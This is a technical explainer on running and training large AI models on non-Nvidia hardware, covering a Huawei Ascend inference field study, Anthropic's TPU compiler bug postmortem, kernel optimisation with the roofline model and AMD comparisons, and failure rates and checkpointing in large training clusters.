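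The risk of a defect grows as more features are turned on, even if any two rarely conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of features has a 2% chance of a defect when used together. With three features on, there are three pairs and about a 94% chance of no defect. With all nine on, there are 36 pairs and the chance falls to 48%.

This count somewhat overstates the testing needed, because many configurations make no sense or share most of their code, and six well-chosen runs are enough to try every pair of nine features in all four on-off states. But those runs can miss defects that appear only when three features interact, and when a run with five features on fails, it is hard to tell which of them caused it. Testers also have to check the output of each run, because an engine that finishes without an error can still give wrong answers. CUDA's many users do much of this testing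 by running unusual combinations.

Users of a newer stack can't always avoid the untested combinations. In Yu's case, the model's attention design limited tensor parallelism to eight chips, so running one model on all 16 of the machine's chips required a second form of parallelism.

### A field study on Huawei's Ascend 910

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published the study in July 2026. It covers two inference jobs on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, running CANN and version 0.13 of vLLM's Ascend plug-in. Both jobs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash models, which combine a mixture-of-experts design with sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the others.

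One job used a quantised model of about 300 GB to score the answers of twenty other language models to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. The other job ran a version of about 540 GB that also accepts images, and tested it on two sets of questions about pictures, MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Yu split this larger model into two pipeline stages of eight devices each, and it took up about 36 GB on each device, out of a working budget of 59 GB.

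Neither job worked at first. Yu had to write twelve patches to the plug-in's source code, mostly for unrelated defects. One crash occurred because the code looked up a weight on every device, including devices that didn't hold that layer. The plug-in also set aside memory for sparse attention only for text-only models, so the image model started normally but crashed on its first real request. Another defect was a buffer that the engine sized during a trial run, which was too small for longer inputs.

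Yu also turned off features that would have made the service faster. Sequence parallelism split the model's internal data into eight parts, but the image code supplied it whole, so the sizes didn't match. A fused kernel for routing tokens to experts failed because it needed token numbers that a start-up trial run didn't supply. Yu ran the image model without graph capture to avoid failures while recording the graph, and found it safest to leave speculative decoding off for the judge.

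The most serious defect made the model's output wrong without causing a crash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries several parallel versions of each token's internal state from layer to layer. At the boundary between pipeline stages, the plug-in merged these versions into one and copied the result back into all of them. If four versions held 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the merge took their average, the next stage would receive 4, 4, 4 and 4. The later layers rely on the differences between versions, which the merge erased. Yu fixed it by passing all the versions across the boundary and merging them only at the end. The plug-in's standard text deployment used a single stage, so its developers had never run this code.

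Under sustained load, the devices also failed occasionally with error codes 507015 (a compute core fault) and 507035 (a vector core fault). The accompanying messages indicated an attempt to use an out-of-range memory address. Each fault killed the worker process. Yu couldn't trace the cause from the serving software and instead added a watchdog program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Each restart took several minutes. Yu doesn't report how often the faults occurred, so their effect on goodput is unknown.

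The judge's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams. With six or more, dozens of requests waited in the queue, time-outs increased and total throughput fell. (Each stream must have carried several requests.) At six streams, throughput per stream had dropped about fivefold. If that drop is relative to the peak, six streams together got only about 30% of the throughput that four did. Yu blames the kernel library and the scheduler, but didn't run the same service on Nvidia GPUs, so the model, the settings or the chip itself could explain part of the limit on throughput.

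Both jobs eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, matching or exceeding the same model in its original framework. These scores rule out the kind of corruption Yu had found between stages, but they are weaker evidence against small errors. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so a score near 58% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a fault that spoiled one answer in a hundred could go unnoticed.

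The study has one author and covers one machine and one engine version, and Yu chose models that strain the least mature parts of the stack. Yu expects simpler models to meet fewer problems and later releases to fix several of these faults. Yu concludes that engineering effort, rather than hardware price, dominates the cost of adopting such chips. The study measures that effort in patches rather than hours or money, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the 50% penalty in the *South China Morning Post*. Its stronger contribution is a list of the ways a port fails. Most of the defects Yu found came from combinations, which fits the arithmetic above.

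### Anthropic's faults on Google's TPUs

Anthropic has far more engineers than Yu's project, but it still served a faulty model for part of the summer of 2025. It runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September, users complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults.

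In the most widespread of the three faults, which had little to do with chips, Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Only the third fault came from the compiler, XLA.

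Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. To save time, the XLA compiler converted some operations to fp32 and left others in bf16. In bf16, probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4008 both round to 0.4004 and tie, while in fp32 the second is larger. Operations that should have picked the same most likely token could therefore pick different ones, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024.

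In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that affected an approximate method for quickly finding the most likely tokens. On TPUs, the compiled version of this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. When Anthropic isolated the fault, it found that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

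The compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for about ten days before Anthropic undid the change. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after matching users' reports to the same bug. It then switched to an exact method and more fp32 arithmetic, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic's quality tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

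The postmortem suggests that silent faults aren't necessarily a sign of inexperience, since XLA is a mature compiler and Anthropic a demanding user. Nvidia's serving engine also silently corrupted DeepSeek's V4 Pro until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. But three faults at one company are too few to show how often each stack fails. Anthropic also had to check every change on three stacks, and Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether that flexibility was worth the trouble.

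Users differ in how quickly they can get a fault repaired. Anthropic worked with Google's XLA engineers on the compiler bug. Yu could patch the open-source plug-in, but could only restart the service after the device faults.

### Checking a port against a trusted version

Engineers look for silent faults with differential testing. They run the same model on the same inputs in two places, the new stack and an implementation they trust, and compare the results. Yu recommends comparing the intermediate results layer by layer as well as the final answers. For layer l, let h be the numbers that come out of the layer. A simple measure of the difference is

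$$\delta_l = \frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{new}} - h_l^{\text{trusted}} \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{trusted}} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. The difference is rarely zero even when both versions are correct, because they round and add numbers in different orders. A single rounding in bf16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. So engineers set a tolerance and look for the first layer where δ exceeds it. If a 40-layer model is split into two 20-layer pipeline stages, and δ stays below 1% through layer 20 but jumps to 30% at layer 21, the fault is probably at the boundary between the stages, where Yu's was.

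The method requires a trusted reference to compare against. A lab with Nvidia GPUs can use its existing CUDA version. A buyer that chose Ascend because it couldn't get Nvidia chips may have to rent Nvidia GPUs or run the model very slowly on ordinary processors. A smaller test model takes less computing, but it may fit on one chip and never use the parallel code where the faults are.

Layer-by-layer comparison can also hide a fault. To save intermediate results, the compiler may have to stop fusing the operations that produce them, in which case the program being tested differs from the one in service. Anthropic's bug behaved differently when debugging tools were on. A careful test therefore also compares final outputs with the tools off, over many batch sizes.

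Automated testing tools miss many compiler bugs. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, five such tools together found only 33.8% of the known bugs in a benchmark, and none of those in graph capture. Most such tools compile and run a model once, so they miss a graph that goes wrong only on the fifth call. A tool built for the study found 23 new bugs by using a language model to vary existing tests.

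A successful start-up is even weaker evidence. When an inference engine starts, it loads the weights, runs made-up inputs to measure memory use, and warms up. These trial runs don't execute the same code as real requests. In Yu's study, several defects appeared only on the first real prompt or after a period of heavy load. Conversely, the expert-routing kernel failed on the trial run because that run had no token IDs, which real text requests would supply.

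If a team measures absorption time to a first correct run, the measurement should therefore end when the answers match those of a trusted version on realistic traffic, not when the server reports that it is ready. Yu found that a new engine version or a changed setting could silently alter the results, so the team has to repeat the comparison after every upgrade.

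## Writing kernels that reach a chip's speed

A port can match a trusted version's answers and still run at a small fraction of the speed the chip can reach. Kernel engineers close that gap by deciding how to split up each operation's matrices, when to fetch data, how many bits to use for each number and which operations to merge. Most of these choices keep the arithmetic units from waiting for memory.

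### The roofline

In 2009 the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple way to estimate a kernel's top speed, the roofline model:

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(\text{peak rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

A kernel's operations per byte is the number of additions and multiplications it does for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. According to *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from main memory. A kernel therefore needs at least 295 operations per byte (989 divided by 3.35) to reach the peak.

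Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers runs far below a chip's peak speed. Each addition reads two numbers from memory and writes one back, moving six bytes in total. This limits the H100 to 0.56 trillion additions per second, or 0.06% of its peak.

Matrix multiplication can do much better because it uses every input number many times. The kernel has to keep those numbers in the chip's small, fast on-chip memory between uses, so engineers cut the matrices into tiles that fit there. Multiplying two square tiles with sides of t numbers takes about 2t³ operations. Loading them takes 4t² bytes, so the kernel does t/2 operations per byte. For two large matrices on an H100, the roofline gives these limits:

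| Tile side | Operations per byte | Attainable rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiles, every number fetched each time | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 128 | 64 | 214 | 22% |
| 512 | 256 | 858 | 87% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 989 | 100% |

Two input tiles and one output tile, each 1,024 elements on a side, take up about 6 MB. Larger tiles would use more fast memory without raising the limit.

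The roofline is only an upper limit on a kernel's speed. Patel and colleagues measured about 720 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 for matrices of the kind Meta used to train a Llama model, although memory bandwidth should have allowed the chip's full 989 trillion.

### Tiles, overlap, number formats and fusion

Real chips have several levels of fast memory, and each needs its own tile size. Engineers often pick sizes by rule of thumb. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute instead used a solver, as described in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), its report on training DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its engineers measured how many clock cycles each stage of a matrix multiplication takes, and the solver chose the tile sizes that make the slowest stage as fast as possible. The new tile sizes alone cut the kernel's running time by 6.55%.

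The solver uses the time of the slowest stage because a good kernel overlaps its stages. Suppose that loading a tile takes 6 microseconds, multiplying it takes 5 and storing the result takes 2. If the stages run one after another, each tile takes 13 microseconds. With two sets of buffers, the kernel can load the next tile while it multiplies the current one and stores the previous one. A tile then finishes every 6 microseconds, and faster multiplication would no longer help because loading is the slowest stage.

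Engineers can also gain speed by building a kernel for one matrix size, but such a kernel can fail on another model. Nvidia's serving engine had a kernel that assumed an internal width of 4,096 numbers per token, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7,168. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected the larger size without adding support for it. This caused the silent corruption that SemiAnalysis later repaired.

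Shorter number formats reduce the bytes a kernel moves. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the operations per byte and doubles the H100's peak to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Shorter formats are also less precise, so engineers usually keep 32 bits for long sums, where rounding errors build up. In the institute's training code, an early line converted data from 16 to 32 bits before a series of steps whose speed depended on memory. The engineers changed the kernels to load 16-bit numbers and convert them inside the core. Conversion time in that part of the model fell from 241 to 8 milliseconds per training step in the forward pass, and from 172 to 6 in the backward pass.

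Fusion matters most when the framework runs a model in eager mode. One training step in the institute's profile launched 206,503 separate kernels, not counting communication, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. One activation function, a SwiGLU variant that clips its inputs, took six kernels each time it ran. The engineers replaced the six with a single kernel that keeps the intermediate results on the chip, and the function's time per step fell from 1.48 seconds to 0.17 seconds.

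Other savings come from not repeating work. The model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through fixed angles. The original code recalculated the sines and cosines of these angles at every step, but the new code calculates them once and stores them.

### Why a CUDA kernel does not translate well to Ascend

A CUDA programmer leaves much of the scheduling to the GPU. When one group of threads waits for memory, the hardware runs another, and caches automatically keep recently used data close by.

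Ascend chips leave more to the programmer than GPUs do. The programmer writes separate code for the matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, and for the vector cores, which handle steps such as normalisation and type conversion. The programmer also writes the copies between main memory and the vector core's small buffer, and decides when they overlap with arithmetic. A GPU thread can multiply and then apply a function to the result in one place, but on the 910C the same work may need an extra round trip through main memory to pass the result from a matrix core to a vector core.

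The right number of pieces to split a job into also depends on the chip. A GPU programmer can split a job into thousands of small groups of threads, and the hardware runs them as space becomes free. Ascend chips have a few dozen large cores. On an Ascend 950PR with 56 vector cores, Shan and Patel found that a small memory test took 182 nanoseconds when split into 56 blocks and 391 when split into 64, apparently because the extra eight blocks had to wait for a second round.

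The institute saw a larger effect in a normalisation step originally written in Triton, a language that also runs on GPUs. The Triton kernel split the work into 4,096 blocks and took 2,307 microseconds on the 910C. A new version in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, used 48 blocks with several rows in each and took 309 microseconds. Both kernels do the same arithmetic, and the vector cores spent about the same share of their time calculating (30% and 32%), so the gain came mostly from how the kernel divided and moved the data.

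Irregular memory access is another difficulty. A vector core applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which works well when they sit next to each other in memory. DeepSeek's sparse attention picks out scattered blocks of earlier text for each token, so the core spends most of its time calculating addresses and copying data. In the profile, the vector units did arithmetic for only 9.5% of the running time of sparse attention's backward pass.

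The institute found that neighbouring tokens chose almost the same blocks, but the kernel fetched them again for each token. Its rewritten kernel processes several tokens together and reads their shared blocks in one continuous pass, which made the backward pass about 1.2 times as fast. A line-by-line translation from CUDA would not have produced this change, because the change depends on which data the model uses and what the Ascend core does well.

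Sometimes it is better to replace the operation itself. Chen and colleagues at Huawei found that convolutions, a standard operation in image models, ran slowly on Ascend, so they replaced the convolutions with equivalent matrix multiplications, which suit the matrix cores. They also replaced FlashAttention, a popular fast attention kernel for Nvidia GPUs, with Huawei's own version.

The Ascend 950's support for thread-based programming narrows the difference, but the chip still has separate matrix and vector cores.

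### Kernel languages

Programmers can write kernels at several levels of abstraction. Lower-level kernels give more control over the chip but take longer to write and are harder to move to other chips.

| Level | Examples | What the programmer sets | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly-like | PTX | Individual instructions | Nvidia GPUs |
| C++-like | CUDA C++, Ascend C | Threads, or cores, buffers and copies | One maker's chips |
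| Block or tile languages in Python | Triton, TileLang | What happens to each block of data | Any chip with a suitable compiler |
| Framework | PyTorch | Operations on whole matrices | Any chip with a kernel library |

Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA code into PTX, an instruction language that Nvidia's driver then translates into machine code for the particular GPU. Few programmers write PTX by hand, and those who do usually want an instruction or control over timing that CUDA C++ doesn't give them.

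In CUDA C++, the programmer chooses how many threads to launch and how they share fast memory. Ascend C requires two programs. One runs on the host processor and determines how to split the data into tiles, and the other runs on the Ascend cores and moves and processes those tiles. An engineer who changes one program often has to change the other.

Triton and TileLang both let programmers write Python code that operates on whole blocks of data. Triton's compiler arranges the threads and most of the memory movement, while TileLang gives the programmer more control over where each tile sits in memory and which steps overlap. Both need a good compiler for each type of chip. The Triton normalisation kernel gave correct answers on Ascend but was seven times slower than the Ascend C version.

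Teams mix programming tools at different levels of abstraction. Shan and colleagues report that, to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X, engineers first replaced slow PyTorch attention code with TileLang kernels, then replaced those with Triton kernels about three weeks later. Other parts of the model used AMD's own kernel library.

### DeepSeek's low-level work on the H800

DeepSeek used PTX on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report.

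Slower links hurt V3 in particular because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so its tokens often have to travel to experts on other chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, about 15%, to manage this traffic so that the other 112 could keep calculating. It also used custom PTX instructions and adjusted the size of the data chunks it sent, so that the traffic took up less fast memory and interfered less with the rest of the GPU. A schedule called DualPipe ran the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another, so the chip had work to do while data travelled.

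DeepSeek's use of PTX shows that skilled engineers can recover part of the performance lost to slower links, but it didn't help the company move off Nvidia chips. PTX is part of Nvidia's platform and works only on Nvidia GPUs, so code written in it is harder to move to other chips than ordinary CUDA C++. Some press reports wrongly took DeepSeek's work to mean that it had got around CUDA.

DeepSeek went further with V4, writing custom kernels for every operation, Shan and colleagues report. Each kernel adds numbers in a fixed order, so it gives the same result however many requests run together, but this makes it somewhat slower. DeepSeek also combined the routing of tokens to experts and the experts' calculations in one kernel. This kernel divides the experts into groups so that some can calculate while others are still sending data, for a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times on V4-Flash. DeepSeek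 has also moved towards a language that other chips can use, and in September 2026 it added Ascend support to TileLang and several of its kernel libraries.

### Nearly tripling MFU on the Ascend 910C

The best-documented case of kernel work on Ascend is the Shenzhen institute's post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The institute updated every parameter, so the chips had to run full forward and backward passes, as in pre-training. It started from open-source training recipes that reached an MFU of 11.67% and raised this to 34.22%.

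In the profiled baseline, communication took 52.2% of device kernel time, or about 41 seconds. Almost half of that communication time went to combining partial results of the same matrices across chips or averaging the chips' training updates. Another 37% went to passing data between groups of chips that held different layers, including time spent waiting for slower groups. Sending tokens to experts took only 14.5%.

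Calculation took about 40 seconds. The largest operations were:

| Operation | Share of calculation time | Time its units spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 12.8% | 52.5% |
| Matrix multiplication for experts | 9.5% | 86.8% |
| Changing number formats | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Choosing blocks for sparse attention, backward pass | 5.5% | 5.5% |
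| Addition | 5.4% | 14.0% |

Only the two kinds of matrix multiplication kept their arithmetic units busy for more than half the time. Even the ordinary kind, which engineers usually tune first, spent 96% of its running time loading data, some of it while also calculating. A fast matrix kernel isn't enough, because several of the slowest operations on the list hardly calculate at all.

The institute made its changes in three groups:

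- **Parallel layout.** The baseline cut each large matrix across four chips so that the model fitted in memory. The new layout cuts attention matrices across two chips and leaves the experts whole, which reduces the number of partial results to combine.
- **Scheduling and memory.** Part of the experts' calculation now runs while the chip waits to learn where to send tokens. The optimiser's data, which training needs only when it updates parameters, sits in the host's memory and arrives in pieces, each loading while the chip works on the one before. This leaves room for larger batches.
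- **Kernels.** The engineers merged or rewrote the small operations described above. An AI agent that the institute built, AuraKernel, sped up the largest ones.

The institute considered DeepSeek's DualPipe, which had worked well on the H800, but rejected it for the 910C. DualPipe needs room for two parts of the model on each chip, and the 910C had less memory to spare than the H800, with its 64 GB already nearly full. DualPipe saves time by computing while tokens are being sent to experts, but sending them took little time on Huawei's faster links.

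By a rough estimate from the published timings, the kernel work removed about 8 of the 78 seconds that calculation and communication took in the profile. Merging and rewriting small operations cut seven parts of the model from 10.2 seconds to 3.5, and faster sparse attention saved about one more second. The kernel work would have made training about 1.1 times as fast if it had come first, or about 1.3 times as fast if it had come last, after the other changes had already shortened the step. In either case, the layout, scheduling and memory changes supplied most of the gain, a factor of roughly 2.3 to 2.6. This estimate treats kernel time as elapsed time, although some kernels run simultaneously.

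The gain of 2.93 times compares a public recipe with a well-tuned version of it, not Ascend with Nvidia. A team that had already tuned its code would have less to gain. The starting point is still realistic for a newcomer, since an organisation without expert engineers would probably begin with the same public code. At 11.67% MFU, that organisation would need almost three times as many chips to match the tuned system's output.

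The final MFU is also higher than the 21% that Beam's developers reached on Nvidia's B300. But the models and tasks differ, and MFU measures each chip only against its own peak, so a slower chip can have a higher MFU and still do less work.

Only part of the gain will carry over to other models. The layout and memory methods should help with any very large mixture-of-experts model on the 910C, but many of the new kernels fit operations specific to DeepSeek-V4. The institute plans to release these kernels separately. That would help others train the same family of models, though a lab with a different model design would have to write its own.

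### AMD's MI300X and its successors

AMD's experience shows that a chip with better specifications than Nvidia's can still perform worse if it lacks good kernels. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months comparing AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100. On paper, the MI300X had 32% more arithmetic speed (1,307 trillion FLOP/s against 989) and 58% more memory bandwidth.

In tests of matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion FLOP/s, or 47% of its peak, while the H100 reached 73% of its peak. The MI300X was 14% slower than the H100 with 16-bit numbers and 22% slower with 8-bit numbers. The matrices were large enough that, under the roofline model, both chips should have reached their peak, so memory bandwidth couldn't explain the difference.

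The MI300X's result came from a special software build by one of AMD's senior engineers. The public version was slower still, partly because AMD had two matrix libraries. PyTorch's usual command for a neural-network layer called the slower library, while a different command for the same multiplication called the faster one. AMD fixed this after the researchers reported it.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured speed. They ran each multiplication 200 times after a warm-up, cleared the cache between runs and took the median. Another benchmark, popular at the time, had found the two chips nearly equal. It left data in the cache and reported the fastest run, which made the kernel look faster than it would be in real training.

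SemiAnalysis's later work shows AMD catching up in some areas. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had acknowledged the software gaps when she met its researchers. A month later, *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel et al., 2025) found that the better chip for inference depended on the task. SemiAnalysis reported that by February 2026, AMD offered more performance for its cost than Nvidia when a single server ran a model with 8-bit numbers on SGLang.

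A new model may at first run far below the speed a chip can reach. In its first test on AMD's MI355X, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 20 tokens per second per GPU, and each user received only 2.4 tokens per second. In 26 days, AMD's engineers made 31 sets of code changes that raised these speeds to 2,256 per GPU and 9.4 per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Almost all of the 110-fold increase in throughput came from replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with proper kernels and switching the model's experts from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

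The 110-fold figure uses a very slow setting as its baseline. The gain over the highest throughput on the first day was 33-fold. At the same speed per user, 10 to 20 tokens per second, throughput rose about 11- to 14-fold between 2 and 21 May. Even the smallest of these gains is many times larger than most differences between competing chips.

At 15 to 30 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's B200 still served about five times as many tokens per GPU as AMD's MI355X. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, and the MI355X's peak compute is 12% higher, so it should match or slightly beat the B200 under the roofline model. SemiAnalysis blames AMD's missing and unfinished kernels for nearly all of the gap. Links between GPUs may explain part of it, because Nvidia's are 1.56 times as fast and the roofline model doesn't account for them.

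Nvidia's kernels were improving too, which makes it harder for a rival to catch up. Throughput for the same model on Nvidia's GB300 system rose from about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU in April 2026 to 11,200 in June, according to PyTorch's blog, although the June figure includes speculative decoding. By AMD's own account, it took the lead on another model, MiniMax-M3, within days of the model's launch in June, but Nvidia soon caught up.

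SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but by July 2026 it saw "a great chance of success", as Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* One of its conditions was that AMD give its engineers enough GPUs for development and testing. AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia sets aside for this work. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, will add to the demand because its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, so engineers will have to write and test separate kernels for each. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use an instruction set very similar to that of the previous generation.

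## Keeping a large cluster running

Fast kernels help only while a job is running, and jobs on thousands of chips stop often. Limiting the lost time requires spare machines, monitoring software and engineers who can find one bad part among tens of thousands.

### Why one fault stops every chip

Large training jobs are synchronous. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The communication library averages these changes across all the chips, and every copy of the model applies the average before the next step begins. If one chip doesn't send its result, the average never completes and the other chips wait. On Nvidia GPUs, a hung job may log nothing until NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, times out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes.

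Many things besides chips can fail. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted about 55,000 incidents over three months in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok:

| What the engineers saw | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| CUDA errors | 36.1% |
| Host processor overloaded or out of memory | 21.1% |
| Deliberate restarts to change code or data | 17.3% |
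| Job hung without an error | 9.9% |
| Full disks and other storage faults | 9.2% |
| Errors in the network between servers | 2.9% |
| Other errors with a clear message | 2.4% |
| Job slowed down | 0.8% |
| Invalid numbers in the results | 0.3% |

The same error can have several causes. In one month, ByteDance jobs running on more than 2,000 GPUs crashed 62 times with illegal memory access errors. The engineers' own code caused 41 of the crashes, and faulty hardware or other infrastructure caused 21. An engineer can't tell from the error message alone whether to fix a kernel or replace a chip.

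Some parts get slower instead of failing, and a synchronous job can go no faster than its slowest chip. *MCCL*, a 2026 paper on communication libraries, points out that such slowdowns can last for thousands of steps because nothing crashes. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that finds slow servers and removes them from the job. In several months of pre-training on thousands of GPUs, the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and its variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

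### Silent data corruption

A damaged chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It resembles the compiler faults that Anthropic and Yu encountered, but here the software is correct, and the same program gives the right answer on an undamaged chip.

Because the chips average their corrections, an error on one chip affects every copy of the model. Suppose 1,000 chips should each send a correction of 1, but one sends a million. The average becomes about 1,001, and every copy applies it. By the time the model's error rate jumps, all the chips hold the same damaged parameters, which don't show which chip caused the problem. Smaller errors can pass unnoticed because training tolerates some noise.

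ByteDance once had GPUs that miscalculated only for one type of number, and only some of the time. Its engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing, with the machines out of service, to identify them. According to Wan and colleagues, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults. ByteDance therefore also runs a small model with a known answer on each machine and replays suspect calculations on different groups of machines. These checks also take a lot of computing time.

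On new hardware, engineers also have to work out whether a bad result comes from the chip, the software or the model's design. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes training a 200-billion-parameter model on 2,048 accelerators of a new type from an unnamed maker. Three early failures took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. A faulty attention kernel caused the first, and poor choices in the model's design and settings caused the other two. The last also wasted 15 days of training.

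### How failures add up

If parts fail independently and at a steady rate, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to their number:

$$\text{time between failures of the job} = \frac{\text{time between failures of one part}}{\text{number of parts}}$$

*MCCL* gives an example in which the link between a server's network card and the switch lasts five years on average, or 43,800 hours. With one such link per GPU, a job on 1,000 GPUs loses a link about every 44 hours. On 10,000 GPUs the interval is 4.4 hours, and on 100,000 it is 26 minutes. Chips, memory and servers also fail, so the actual time between failures is shorter.

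After a failure the job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. Frequent checkpoints mean less work to repeat but more time spent saving. Let S be the time to save, T the time between saves and M the mean time between failures. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{S}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives a rule that John Young published in 1974:

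$$T = \sqrt{2SM}$$

At that interval the job loses a share of √(2S/M). For a save that takes two minutes:

| Mean time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost, before restart delays |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 54 minutes | 7% |
| 3 hours | 27 minutes | 15% |
| 90 minutes | 19 minutes | 21% |
| 26 minutes | 10 minutes | 39% |

The last row is only a rough guide because the formula assumes failures are rare compared with saves. Still, it shows that methods good enough for 10,000 chips fail at 100,000.

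Faster saving greatly reduces lost time. ByteDance's system copies the model's state to the host's memory while the next training step runs, and it keeps backups on other machines. In a test with a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method. With a failure every three hours, the formula gives a loss of 5% for the standard method and 0.2% for ByteDance's.

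If failures come every three hours and each restart takes ten minutes, the job loses another 5 to 6% of its time to restarts. ByteDance keeps a few spare machines running with the software already loaded, ready to take over from failed ones. *SPARe*, a 2026 conference paper by Lee, Chen and colleagues, warns that above 100,000 GPUs restarts can take up most of a run's time. Their method avoids some restarts by storing copies of the data on several groups of chips, so that the other groups can cover for a failed server.

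### Records on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs

The best-known interruption record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. In July 2024, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. That is one every 2.78 hours, which Wan and colleagues and others quote as the time between hardware failures. But Meta attributed only 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions to hardware, or about one every four hours.

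Meta's software handled almost all of these interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. With an unplanned interruption every 3.1 hours and less than 10% of the time lost, the checkpoint formula implies that each save held up training for less than a minute.

ByteDance did better in 2025. Over a three-month run on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs, productive time was up to 97% of the total. It fell slightly late in the run, when the team first switched on code for long inputs and the machines began to fail more often. The run had 175 incidents, 20 of them deliberate changes to code or data. The other 155 amount to about one every 14 hours, so ByteDance's job stopped less often per GPU than Meta's. It also recovered quickly, and in 128 cases the system removed the faulty machine and restarted the job automatically.

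Other developers report similar figures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from the phone maker vivo, gives 99% "effective training uptime" on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5. That run joined several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, so its lower figure doesn't imply worse engineering than ByteDance's. The developers also define lost time differently, so a difference of two or three points between them means little.

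### What new hardware adds

Microsoft's record is more useful for a buyer of unfamiliar chips because it starts with the first months of use. When Microsoft began using more than 1,600 of the new accelerators in March 2025, it saw an average of 5.5 disruptions a day, or about one per 7,000 hours of chip time. Meta's run had one unplanned interruption per 51,000 hours of chip time, so the rate on the new accelerators was about seven times as high. The ratio is rough because Microsoft counted disruptions across a cluster and Meta counted those that stopped a single job.

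At first, Microsoft's operators found and fixed each fault by hand, and a stopped job took an average of 2.5 hours to resume. By July the average was about ten minutes. If every disruption had stopped the job, 2.5-hour recoveries would have left it idle 37% of the time, and ten-minute recoveries 4%. The longest run without a failure grew from 24 hours to 80, with a setback in May.

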